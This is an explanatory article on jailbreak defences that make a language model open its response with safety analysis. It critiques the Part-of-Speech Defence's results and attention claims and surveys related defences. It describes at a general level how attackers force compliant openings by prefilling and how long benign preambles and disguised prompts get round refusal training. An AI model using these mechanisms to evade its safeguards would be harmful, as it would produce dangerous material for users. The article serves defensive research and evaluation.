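# Opening a response with safety analysis as a jailbreak defence

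## How a model's first words affect whether it refuses

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for harmful material. A jailbreak is a prompt or other manipulation that gets a model to produce such material anyway. Many defences against jailbreaks filter the request or inspect the finished answer. Others require the model to use the first few words or sentences of its response to write something relevant to safety, such as what the key words of the request mean, what the user seems to want, or whether the request is harmful, before it answers or refuses. This approach can be called front-loading, and the case for it rests on the fact that these models write their responses from left to right.

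### Generation, one token at a time

A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", where the next token is "all" with a probability of 0.44 and "the" with a probability of 0.33. Software then picks one token, either the most probable (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. In the example, adding "all" raises the probability that the next token is "the" to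 0.77.

The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ are the tokens of the response, then

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

and the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Every factor after the first depends on tokens that the model itself has just produced. Those tokens are evidence about what sort of text this is, just as the prompt is. After "Sure, here is", the likeliest continuation is the thing requested. After "I cannot", it is the rest of a refusal, and Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, point out that a model should pick up this pattern from ordinary text, before any safety training.

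A single sampled token can determine whether a model refuses or complies. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) looked at the first-token probabilities of Vicuna-7B, a small open model, during a jailbreak. "Sure" dominated, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which typically begin a refusal or a disclaimer, were still among the top candidates. The temperature setting changes these probabilities by dividing all the scores before the softmax, and a value above 1 flattens the distribution. In a four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin, a temperature of 10 lowers the top probability from 0.44 to 0.27. A model that nearly always refuses under greedy decoding may therefore begin to comply when the temperature is high. To address this, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) starts with a short greedy run, since a few tokens are typically enough to show whether the model is refusing.

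### When someone else writes the opening

Some invented numbers make the stakes clearer. Suppose that a model, faced with harmful requests, opens with a refusal 90% of the time. Having done so, it stays safe to the end in 98% of cases. In the other 10% it opens compliantly, and then it recovers and stays safe in only 5% of cases. Overall safety is

0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.887

or 88.7%. Now let an attacker force the compliant opening. The first term disappears and safety falls to 5%, although nothing inside the model has changed. The 88.7% was almost entirely a fact about the opening.

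Developers can improve such a model either by making refusal openings more common or by making it better at recovering from a bad start. The two methods behave very differently under attack.

| Invented model | Opens with a refusal | Safe after a compliant opening | Safe overall | Safe when the compliant opening is forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 5% | 88.7% | 5% |
| More refusal openings | 99% | 5% | 97.1% | 5% |
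| Better recovery | 90% | 50% | 93.2% | 50% |

In ordinary use the second model looks best. Against an attacker who controls the opening it is no better than the original.

An easy way to force an opening is to prefill it. Someone other than the model writes the start of the response, and the model continues from there. The probabilities in the product formula depend only on the tokens in the context, so a typed "Sure" has the same effect as a sampled one. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling to fix the format of an answer (an opening brace makes the model start straight away on structured data) or to keep a character in role-play. Developers also used it to get round unnecessary refusals, according to *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's current guide. From the Claude 4.6 models onward, Anthropic's interface rejects requests that end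 in a prefilled response, though earlier models still accept them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can still prefill, because they control the decoding. A defender can prefill a safe opening as easily as an attacker can prefill a compliant one.

### Attention

The product formula leaves open how strongly each earlier token affects the next one. In a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, much of that depends on attention, a set of weights that the model computes afresh at every position. For each token the network derives three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process position i, it compares the query of token i with the key of every token j up to and including i, and a softmax turns the comparisons into weights:

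sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

Here qᵢ · kⱼ is the dot product, which is large when the two lists point in similar directions, d is their length, and the sum runs over all tokens m up to i. The output at position i is the sum of the value lists, each multiplied by its weight. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, gave this formula. The formula divides by √d because very large dot products would otherwise hamper training. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would receive weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Jurafsky and Martin use a sentence about a chicken that did not cross the road "because it", where "it" could at that point mean the chicken or the road. They show high weights from "it" to both words.

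The attention weights at each position sum to one, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. If all scores were equal and the context held only a 50-token request and the response, the request would have half the weight once the response was 50 tokens long, and a tenth once it was 450 tokens long. Real scores are far from equal, and a model can keep a high weight on a word thousands of tokens back, so the request's share tends to shrink as the response grows but doesn't always. There is also no single measure of a model's attention to its prompt. Each layer has several attention heads (eight in the original transformer) that compute separate weights, and a model may have from a dozen to a hundred layers. Any single figure is an average that depends on how the researcher chose to calculate it.

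### Refusals, system prompts and jailbreaks

Models learn to refuse in the later stages of training. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on example requests with suitable responses. Some of these responses are refusals, such as an apology and a reason in reply to a request for someone's social security number. In preference alignment, the model trains on pairs of responses to the same request and learns to make the better one more probable than the worse one.

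The resulting refusals mostly begin with the same few words. Qi and colleagues gave two older open models the 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI test set. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. *SDialog* (2025) found that most refusals from the later Llama 3 8B Instruct began with the token "I". First tokens for harmless requests were much more varied, and the most common, "Here", had an average probability of 0.26.

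Operators, the companies or people who deploy a model, can also steer it without any training. Their software can place a system prompt, a block of instructions that users usually can't see, before the user's words. This prompt can run to thousands of tokens. It is easy to change because it only adds context and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but everything else in the context, including an attacker's text, also influences the model and can weaken the prompt's effect.

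Some jailbreaks present the request as fiction or role-play, some encode or translate it, and others use automatic search to find wordings that work. Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD-SLM*, ran nine attacks against seven small models and found that success rates varied widely. On Llama 2, an attack that evolves its prompts with a genetic algorithm succeeded 98.65% of the time, while one in which a second model revises the prompt over several rounds succeeded 13.85% of the time. Averaged over the nine attacks, success rates ranged from 43.84% for Llama 2 to 73.99% for Yi. All seven models date from 2023 or early 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. The variation between attacks is more useful, because it means that a defence's score depends heavily on which attacks its designers chose.

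### Comparing two models' predictions

Researchers who want to know what safety training changed need a way to compare a model before and after it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two sets of next-token probabilities P and Q it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) × ln(P(v) / Q(v))

with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary. Imagine a vocabulary of just two tokens, "I" and "Sure". The safety-trained model P gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the original model Q gives them 0.5 each. Then D(P ‖ Q) = 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), which is about 0.37. Identical predictions would give zero. The order matters, since swapping P and Q here gives about 0.51, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

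Researchers give both models the same request and the same start of a response, compute the divergence for the next token, then move one token along and repeat. When Qi and colleagues did this with harmful answers, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. They call this pattern shallow safety alignment.

### How researchers score a defence

The main measure is nearly always the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack. If 66 of the 330 HEx-PHI instructions produced harmful answers, the rate would be 20%. A lower rate is safer. Qi and colleagues use this term only for tests with an attack, and call the share without an attack the harmfulness rate. The distinction is useful because a defence can do well on plain harmful requests and badly on disguised ones.

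A quick way to decide whether a response is harmful is to search it for stock refusal phrases and count it as safe if one appears. This method counts a response as safe even if it apologises and then supplies the harmful material, and it counts a refusal as harmful if it uses none of the listed phrases. Front-loading makes both errors worse. A defence that inserts "I'm sorry" passes the test automatically, whatever follows, and one that starts with definitions may refuse in words that are not on the list. Another language model can judge the response instead. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 for this, and Mia and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini. A model judge can consider the whole response, but it also makes mistakes, and two judges may disagree about what counts as harmful. Success rates from different papers are therefore rarely strictly comparable.

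A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so the second measure is the false-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The most informative test cases are harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. Even a low rate can matter in practice. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a model with a false-refusal rate of 2% refuses about twenty harmless requests for every harmful one it receives.

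The third group of tests measures general ability. MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 areas, from medicine to law, and GSM8K consists of school-level arithmetic word problems. A defence that rewrites the start of every response could lower scores on these tests by distracting the model, or by putting a paragraph of definitions where the marking software expects an answer. It also makes responses slower and more expensive, because the model must generate the extra tokens even for harmless requests.

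### Three kinds of opening, and three ways to produce them

The openings that defenders use differ in how far they commit the rest of the response. A refusal opening, such as "I'm sorry", commits it almost completely, which is good for a harmful request and bad for a harmless one, so defenders need to use it selectively. An explanation of the request, which may define the key words or state the user's intent, leaves the outcome open and gives the model relevant text to build on. A verdict, such as "harmful" or "safe", explicitly commits the response to refusing or complying. Explanations and verdicts also carry a risk, because they influence what the model writes next, as any other text does. An innocent-sounding explanation or a mistaken "safe" may therefore lead the model to comply with a harmful request, much as a compliant opening does.

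Prompting is the simplest way to get any of these. *Sugar-Coated Poison* (2025), for example, proposes a Part-of-Speech Defence, a system prompt that tells the model to define the key verbs and nouns of a request before answering. Prompting requires no access to the model's internals, but the model may fail to follow the instruction.

A second way is to change the decoding, the step that chooses each token from the model's probabilities. The most direct version is a prefill, in which the operator fixes the first tokens. Less drastically, Xu and colleagues train a second copy of the model on refusals and, for the first few tokens only, raise the probability of tokens that the copy favours more than the original does. They note that doing this for the whole response could make it overly conservative and slow. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) lists several other methods that adjust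 token probabilities, including one in which trained networks assess candidate tokens during generation and steer the choice towards safer ones.

The third way is training, which changes the model's parameters so that it produces the desired opening without a special prompt or decoding software. Training takes more resources, and Mia and colleagues warn that it may affect the model's general ability. Of the three ways, only training can also teach the model what to do after the opening.

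## The Part-of-Speech Defence, which explains key verbs and nouns first

Wu, Xiong and colleagues described the Part-of-Speech Defence (POSD) in *Sugar-Coated Poison*, published in November 2025 in the Findings volume of EMNLP, a large conference on language technology. Most of the paper is about a jailbreak that gets a model to write plenty of harmless text before the harmful part. POSD takes up a short subsection near the end and part of the appendix, with one small table of results.

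Wu and colleagues argue that a harmful request can look innocent as a whole sentence even when its verbs and nouns reveal what any answer would have to contain. If a model has to explain those words first, its response will already spell out the danger before it answers or refuses. They also make a separate claim about the model's internals, that the early explanation keeps its attention more evenly spread over the output.

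### From request to system prompt

POSD starts outside the model, where ordinary software splits the user's text into words and looks them up in WordNet, an English dictionary database that lists the parts of speech each word can be. The software keeps the verbs and nouns. The paper's main text calls these words "gerunds", but the appendix makes it clear that they are verbs and nouns. The software then puts the two lists into a fixed template, adds the user's original text and sends the result to the model. An operator can therefore use POSD with a model that is only available through a company's interface.

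The template opens with a call for a "comprehensive safety and intent review". The model must then pick out the most important words on the lists, judging by their weight in the sentence rather than their frequency, and briefly define each one. The sample definitions cover "steal" (taking someone's property without permission), "money" (a medium of exchange) and "calculus" (a branch of mathematics). Next, the model must write a response based on its understanding of these words. If they are only a report of an event or a request for help, it should give safe, legal and practical advice. If the intent may be improper, it should explain why it is refusing and avoid risky content. Finally, the response must meet ethical standards and not encourage risky behaviour.

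The paper contains two versions of this prompt. The one printed with the worked examples also sets the response format: the model must list the key words, give their meanings and state whether the request is safe (true or false) before responding. Wu and colleagues do not say which version produced which results, although their printed GPT-4 example does include a safety verdict.

Looking words up in a dictionary is a crude way to tag them, because words such as "fire", "charge" and "kill" can be nouns or verbs depending on context. WordNet covers English, so requests in other languages or with deliberately misspelt words would produce short or empty lists. The defence in *KG-DF* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also starts by extracting key terms, but it uses a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, partly because altered spellings defeat simpler methods. A bad list does limited damage in POSD because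 the model still sees the user's full text, but the model then has to find the important words itself and the tagging adds nothing.

### Two requests, worked through

Wu and colleagues show what GPT-4 does with a harmless request, a problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students. Two real numbers x and y, both greater than 1, satisfy

logₓ(yˣ) = 10 and log_y(x⁴ʸ) = 10

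and the task is to find xy. GPT-4 began by defining "exist", "find" and "numbers", and even gave a definition of xy. It noted that the user wanted a mathematical problem solved and gave the verdict "True", meaning safe. Only then did it start on the algebra, which is short. The two conditions are the same as x · logₓ(y) = 10 and 4y · log_y(x) = 10. Since logₓ(y) × log_y(x) = 1, multiplying them gives 4xy = 100, so xy = 25, which was GPT-4's answer. None of the definitions plays any visible part in the solution.

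Suppose that one user writes "My bicycle was stolen last night. What should I do?" and another writes "How do I steal a bicycle?" Once the software has reduced "stolen" to its dictionary form, both lists contain "steal" and "bicycle". The model would define these words in the same way for the victim and the thief, so the definitions would not help it distinguish the two requests. It would need the grammar, including the past tense and the word "my", which the lists leave out.

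The template has an explicit rule for this case, which gives "was stolen" as an example of words that describe a fact and instructs the model to help. So in Wu and colleagues' own example, the rule distinguishes the two users, not the definition. Definitions have the same limitation with negation. "How do I avoid poisoning my dog?" and "How do I poison my dog?" share their two most alarming words, and although the list would include the verb "avoid", it would leave out "not" and "never".

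Definitions are more likely to help when an attacker has hidden the harmful part of a prompt in other text. For example, a prompt might contain several hundred words of fiction in which one character asks another how to forge a prescription. The lists would include "forge" and "prescription" among dozens of words about the setting and characters. The model is told to choose words by their weight, so its task is to find those two. Writing "forge: to make a false copy in order to deceive" would restate the harmful part without the story around it. But a longer story would produce longer lists, and the model could still choose the wrong words.

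### Results against the paper's own attack

Wu and colleagues tested POSD with AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. Many researchers use only 50 of them, sometimes the 50 that an automatic toxicity scorer rates highest. Wu and colleagues used all 520 because such scorers can rate a harmful request no higher than an innocent one. They disguised each request with their own attack and ran it on GPT-4-0613 (a version from June 2023) and DeepSeek-R1 (an open-weight reasoning model from January 2025).

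| Model | Attack success without POSD | Attack success with POSD | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0613 | 91.79% | 35.83% | 55.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 22.88% | 77.12 |

Chance in the choice of requests cannot explain falls of this size. For a success rate p measured on n requests, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

which gives 2.1 percentage points for GPT-4 with POSD and 1.8 for DeepSeek-R1. Doubling these gives approximate 95% ranges of 32% to 40% and 19% to 27%. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, point out that many sets of this kind contain duplicates and requests that no model could fulfil. Yet even if AdvBench were worth only 50 independent requests, the margin for GPT-4 would be about 14 points either way, and the fall is four times that. (The two GPT-4 percentages match no whole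 number of successes out of 520, so a few responses may have dropped out of the count.)

POSD has a large effect on this attack but leaves many harmful answers. The attack still worked on 119 of the 520 requests with DeepSeek-R1 and on more than a third with GPT-4.

### The judge's errors

GPT-4 also judged the responses behind these figures, rating each one from 1, for a refusal or an irrelevant reply, to 10, for a full and harmful answer. To choose a judge, Wu and colleagues compared several on Chao and colleagues' set of 300 pairs of prompts and responses, 200 from jailbreak attempts and 100 harmless ones that superficially resemble harmful ones. Three experts labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct.

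GPT-4 agreed with the majority on 90.3% of the pairs. It marked 10.0% of the harmless responses as harmful (false positives) and missed 9.1% of the harmful ones (false negatives). A search for stock refusal phrases did far worse, with 56.0% agreement and 64.2% false positives. The paper's list includes "illegal" and "unethical", so a response that defined theft as illegal and then explained how to commit it would count as a refusal.

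If the judge made errors at the same rates on the POSD responses, simple algebra would correct for them. The observed success rate is a mixture of harmful responses that the judge catches and harmless ones that it wrongly marks:

observed = true × (1 − FNR) + (1 − true) × FPR

where FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates. Rearranged, this becomes

true = (observed − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

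With POSD, the corrected rates would be 31.9% for GPT-4 and 15.9% for DeepSeek-R1, a little better than the published ones. Without POSD, the formula gives impossible rates of 101% for GPT-4 and 111% for DeepSeek-R1. A judge that misses 9.1% of harmful responses should report a success rate of about 91% when every response is harmful, but this one reported 100%. Its error rates on the 300 pairs evidently don't apply to these responses, perhaps because the undefended answers were so plainly harmful that the judge rarely missed one.

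The error rates of GPT judges also vary in other studies. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested GPT-4-0613 with almost the same judging prompt on 100 pairs from AdvBench. The judge agreed with three experts 92.0% of the time, with 4.8% false positives and 13.2% false negatives. Correcting POSD's figures with those rates would give 37.8% and 22.0%. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a newer judge, GPT-4.1-mini, agreed with humans on 91.3% of its own responses but only 13.4% of those from DeepSeek-7B, a small model related to DeepSeek-R1.

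Ambiguous responses are the hardest to judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) includes a test set without plain refusals, on which the JailbreakBench judge reached 85.5% accuracy but only 64.7% precision, so more than a third of the responses it marked as harmful were harmless according to the human labels. POSD may well produce more ambiguous responses, with definitions and remarks about safety before partial or general advice. A judge could mistake the definitions of dangerous words for harmful content, or the safety verdict for a refusal. Human labels for a few hundred of the defended responses would show which error is more common. No plausible correction comes close to cancelling the fall in the success rate, but such corrections make the remaining rate uncertain by several points in either direction.

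### Two or three more mathematics problems

Wu and colleagues also tested general ability by giving both models the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with and without POSD. With POSD, GPT-4's score rose from 3.33% to 6.66% and DeepSeek-R1's from 76.67% to 83.33%. They conclude that POSD preserves the models' general ability, and suggest that attention to verbs and nouns is useful for other tasks too.

In problems solved, GPT-4 went from one to two and DeepSeek-R1 from 23 to 25. Treating the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference between the scores is

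√(p₁(1 − p₁)/30 + p₂(1 − p₂)/30)

For DeepSeek-R1, the gain is 6.7 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.00596 + 0.00463), or 10.3 points. The approximate 95% range for the true effect runs from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 27. For GPT-4, the gain is 3.3 points, with a standard error of 5.6, though the formula is unreliable with so few correct answers.

Because both runs used the same problems, only those that a model solved in one run and failed in the other help measure POSD's effect. In the most favourable case, DeepSeek-R1 solved two extra problems with POSD and lost none. If POSD had no effect, each of those two problems would have been equally likely to be solved only with POSD or only without it, so both would have favoured the same run half the time. With scores around 80%, a test would need nearly 300 problems for a gain of 6.7 points to reach two standard errors.

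Repeated runs of a single model can differ by as much. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation in their scores ranged from 5 to 15 points on AIME 2024 and two other sets. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. Wu and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from sampling but gives them in effect one run per problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues also report sensitivity to prompt formatting, which a temperature of zero doesn't remove, and POSD changes the prompt a lot. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of training methods for reasoning models, says a three-point gain from a single run is usually noise.

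The test is little better at detecting harm. GPT-4 solved one problem without POSD, so its score could not have dropped by more than 3.33 points. DeepSeek-R1 started with a higher score, and its result makes a drop of more than about 14 points unlikely. Some of its answers may also have been memorised, since *One Symptom, Three Levers* notes that AIME 2024 problems are partly present in training data. The added definitions probably wouldn't change a memorised answer, even if they impaired the model's reasoning. The AIME results therefore make it unlikely that POSD severely harms a strong model's performance at mathematics, but they can't support the claim that it helps.

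### Which part of the prompt does the work

The fall in attack success is real, but it is the effect of the whole prompt. Besides asking for definitions, the template reminds the model about safety and ethics, tells it to examine the user's intent and instructs it to refuse improper requests. The second version also demands a verdict. The lists of words could have their own effect, even if the model never defines them, because they show it the key terms separately from the attacker's framing. Wu and colleagues did not test these parts separately.

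The safety reminder might account for some or even most of the fall. Researchers also use such a reminder on its own, without any definitions, in a defence called Self-Reminder, which puts an instruction to follow safety guidelines in the system prompt. If Self-Reminder worked as well as POSD against the same attack, explaining the verbs and nouns would add no protection against it.

In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025), Self-Reminder lowered attack success by at most 16%. The effect varied between model families, and attack success rose slightly for one of them, MobileLLaMA. These were small models, and some had little safety training for a reminder to build on. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 are far larger and follow instructions more reliably, so a reminder might well help them more, but Wu and colleagues did not try one.

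Liu and colleagues built a defence that uses a request's key terms to find an explicit warning. To create its database, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo write sentences on everyday subjects and on topics such as fraud and child abuse, then turn them into short factual statements, each linking two things by a relation. When a request arrives, the software extracts its key terms, converts them into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and retrieves the statements whose lists are most similar. It adds these statements to the input as a warning, along with the user's request. The model compares the warning with the request, then refuses if they conflict and answers normally if they don't.

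Liu and colleagues report that attack success was close to zero on Vicuna-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Because the warning is part of the input, the result is not evidence that safety text works better at the start of a response. The warning also differs in content from POSD's text. A warning about fraud identifies a problem, whereas a definition of "money" is neutral and even a definition of "steal" only hints at one.

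DeepSeek-R1 also makes it harder to argue that the definitions work because they come first. It writes a chain of thought, or reasoning text, before its visible response, so the definitions aren't among its opening tokens unless it works them out there. Yet POSD had a larger effect on DeepSeek-R1 than on GPT-4, which writes no separate chain of thought. One possible explanation is that DeepSeek-R1 considered the template's safety rules while reasoning, in which case the definitions may have mattered little, but the success rates alone can't show whether it did.

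Testing the parts separately would require only a few more versions of the system prompt, run on the same 520 requests and the same two models.

| System prompt | Compare with | What the difference would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reminder and refusal rules only | No system prompt | The effect of the reminder and rules |
| Lists of verbs and nouns only | No system prompt | The effect of showing the key words separately |
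| Lists, plus definitions at the start | Lists only | The effect of writing definitions |
| Full prompt without the true/false verdict | Full prompt | The effect of the verdict |
| Full prompt with definitions of unimportant words | Full prompt | Whether it matters which words the model defines |
| Full prompt with the definitions after the answer | Full prompt | Whether it matters that the definitions come first |

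The last comparison is the most relevant to front-loading. If definitions at the end worked just as well, the benefit would have to come from the instructions, because text that follows an answer cannot influence it.

### Gaps in the testing

Wu and colleagues did not test POSD on harmless requests that sound dangerous, so its false-refusal rate on them is unknown. The AIME problems can't measure it, because they don't sound dangerous. False refusals are a serious risk for a defence that directs the model to individual words. Chao and colleagues built 100 harmless requests to match their 100 harmful ones by topic, partly to catch defences that refuse whenever certain words appear. One harmful request asks for a business plan for a fake charity that enriches its owner. Its harmless partner asks about businesses that have illegally used donations for private gain. The key nouns are nearly the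 same, and a POSD model would write similar definitions for both. POSD's rule about reported events should protect the second request, but only a test could show whether it does. Liu and colleagues did test their own defence for this problem, using XSTest, a set of confusing but safe requests.

The choice of attack is just as narrow. Wu and colleagues tested POSD only against their own attack, although they had run 14 others on the same 520 requests for the offensive part of the paper. One of those succeeded 89.42% of the time on GPT-4-0613 and 90.76% on DeepSeek-R1, so they had a second strong attack available for both models. They had designed POSD around their explanation of why their own attack works, so POSD should look best against it. The attack was also fixed and took no account of POSD, and as Chao and colleagues note, such tests give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker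 could achieve.

The table also omits rival defences, even Self-Reminder, which would have needed only a sentence or two of system prompt. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) tests another prompt-based defence more broadly, across 33 models and 23 conditions. It has 849,321 scored responses to harmful prompts both with and without the defence, compared with about 1,040 of each in the POSD test on AdvBench. On a ten-point scale of harmfulness, the AlcaTRAz defence reduced the average from 6.65 to 4.48, and the share of responses scoring 8 or more fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. The paper describes the reduction as substantial but says too many severe responses remain for the defence to be used alone. It also considers safety and usefulness together.

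As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of POSD or tested it on a model released in 2026. The attack has received more attention. *CASI Leaderboard Shifts*, a March 2026 report from F5 Labs, a security company's research arm, describes it as less successful against newer models but still highly effective. The report gives no success rates for those models and does not test POSD. It also describes the attack as a multi-turn conversation, whereas Wu and colleagues used a single prompt, so the two may not have measured quite the same thing.

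## Whether early explanation keeps attention spread across the output

*Sugar-Coated Poison* explains POSD's effect in terms of attention. According to Wu and colleagues, a model that writes a lot of harmless text attends less and less to its prompt, including any harmful part, and so becomes less likely to refuse. They call this Defense Threshold Decay. The model's attention to its own output also concentrates on the most recent tokens, and the response can drift from its original topic. Definitions at the start should counter both trends, because they repeat the dangerous words in the output and, in the paper's words, leave attention "more evenly distributed across the output".

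The paper's appendix adds a simpler explanation. The definitions make the first tokens of the response reflect the harmful intent, which triggers the refusals that the model learned in training. Both explanations could be true, but unlike the first, this one doesn't need attention to stay spread out, because the refusal could be triggered within a sentence or two.

### One harmless prompt

The evidence for Defense Threshold Decay comes mainly from one harmless prompt, a twelve-word request for a strategy to protect a government database. Wu and colleagues gave it to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model (the paper calls it both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1). They generated 512 tokens, averaged the attention weights across all heads in the last layer, and compared the averages for the two halves of the prompt.

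During the first ten tokens, the model attended most to the beginning and end of the prompt, and above all to its first token. By the end, attention to the first half had fallen to around 0.5, and attention to the second half from 0.3 to nearly 0.

The fall in attention to the second half of the prompt is about what dilution alone would produce. The twelve-word prompt is perhaps 14 tokens. If all 526 tokens of prompt and response had equal weight, the second half of the prompt would get 7/526, or 1.3%, which is also nearly 0. The first half is more surprising, since 0.5 would be almost forty times its equal share. Language models often put a large weight on the first token of a text, whatever it is, which is called an attention sink. If most of the 0.5 is on that token, the figure is weak evidence about whether the model is still using the request.

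The argument itself also has a problem, because the jailbreak succeeds only if the model still acts on the harmful part of the prompt after all that harmless text. A last-layer attention average close to zero therefore can't mean that the prompt's words have lost their influence.

Wu and colleagues' jailbreak succeeded more often after 512 tokens of harmless text than after 256. This suggests that length matters, although they changed both the prompt and the token limit to get the longer text. The comparison also doesn't show that attention is the reason.

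### What the Gini coefficient can show

For attention within the output, Wu and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. Sort the n attention weights from smallest to largest and let cᵢ be the sum of the first i. Then

G = (n + 1 − 2 × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / cₙ) / n

Four weights of 0.25 give running totals of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which sum to 2.5, so G = (5 − 5)/4 = 0. Weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.8 give running totals of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, which sum to 1.35, so G = (5 − 2.7)/4 = 0.575. A higher G means that fewer tokens hold more of the attention. Over the 512 tokens, G rose from 0.4 to 0.8.

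Longer output could cause this rise by itself, even if the way the model weights tokens by distance never changed. For example, if the weight on an output token always halved with every 35 tokens of distance, the Gini coefficient of the model's attention would be 0.11 after 35 tokens, 0.41 after 140 and 0.80 after 512, because a longer response contains more old tokens with tiny weights. Testing whether the weighting itself changes would require comparing windows of the same length, such as the latest 100 tokens at different points in the response.

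The coefficient also doesn't depend on position. In the example with four weights, it is 0.575 whether the weight of 0.8 falls on the newest token or the oldest. The coefficient's rise to 0.8 therefore can't establish Wu and colleagues' conclusion that attention moved to recent tokens. The coefficient is also a poor test of POSD, because it would rise if the definitions worked by attracting a lot of attention throughout the answer.

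The paper reports no attention measurement with POSD switched on. A later figure tracks attention to the prompt, but only during the jailbreak without the defence. The claim that POSD spreads attention is therefore a conjecture, and a slightly awkward one, because the definitions are also output and attention to them should fade too. Under the halving rule above, a definition 470 tokens back would have less than a ten-thousandth of the newest token's weight. Definitions could still matter a great deal when the answer begins, just after the model has written them, which fits the appendix's explanation better.

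### Attention to the harmful words

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) looked for the problem in the prompt instead. In *Attention Slipping*, they measured how much attention a model gives to the harmful request itself when it is about to write its first token, and divided this by the attention the same request gets without any jailbreak text around it. This ratio, the attention rate, is 1 if the jailbreak text makes no difference and 0.5 if it halves the attention to the request.

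Hu and colleagues used 100 AdvBench requests and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and measured attention in every head of every layer. As an automatic attack improved the text it added to the requests, the attention rate fell in all four models. In Gemma 2, the median fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. The added text was as long at the end of the attack as at the start, so dilution can't explain the fall. Two other kinds of attack showed the same pattern when the researchers replaced varying amounts of the jailbreak text with a meaningless placeholder. This is much better evidence than a single harmless prompt, but it is still a correlation. A change elsewhere in the model could both lower attention to the request and cause the harmful answer.

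Their defence, Attention Sharpening, makes attention to the prompt less even. It divides the attention scores by a temperature T below 1 before the softmax, and keeps the prompt's total weight, A, the same:

αⱼ′ = A × exp(sⱼ / T) / Σₘ exp(sₘ / T)

The sum covers only the prompt's tokens. With A = 1 and T = 0.4, the weights in the earlier three-token example change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.92, 0.08 and 0.01, and their Gini coefficient rises from 0.38 to 0.61. Attention Sharpening thus deliberately increases the kind of inequality that POSD's designers want to reduce, but in the prompt rather than the output.

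Hu and colleagues tested sharpening on jailbreak prompts that had already worked, so the success rate without a defence was 100%. Sharpening lowered it to 28% for Gemma 2, 47% for Llama 3.1, 53% for Qwen 2.5 and 75% for Mistral. They chose a temperature for each model to balance safety against quality. The quality of ordinary answers fell slightly. On average, a GPT-4 judge preferred them to an older reference model's answers 80.7% of the time, down from 83.2%. In a separate test, they ran an automatic attack directly against the defended models. It succeeded 23% of the time on average at T = 0.2, compared with 42% without sharpening. Much of the drop came from Qwen 2.5, where the success rate fell from 63% to 11%. They did not report false refusals.

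Sharpening increases the weight of whichever tokens already score highest, and these need not be the harmful ones. Hu and colleagues acknowledge two ways it might work but don't establish which happens. Attention may concentrate on the harmful request and trigger a refusal, or it may concentrate on the jailbreak text, so that the model loses track of the request and fails to answer it. In the second case, the defence would work without making the model any better at recognising harm.

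### Shifting selected heads

A more targeted method raises attention only to the words that state what the user wants. Li, Jiang and Wei (2025), in *DETAM*, first look for the attention heads that behave differently when a jailbreak fails and when it succeeds. For each head they calculate

S = (A(P) − A(T)) / A(P)

where A(P) is the average attention per token to the user's core request and A(T) is the average per token to the jailbreak text. Suppose that a head gives 0.02 to each request token and 0.01 to each jailbreak token when the model refuses, and the reverse when it complies. S is then 0.5 in the first case and −1 in the second, a difference of 1.5. DETAM selects the heads with large differences.

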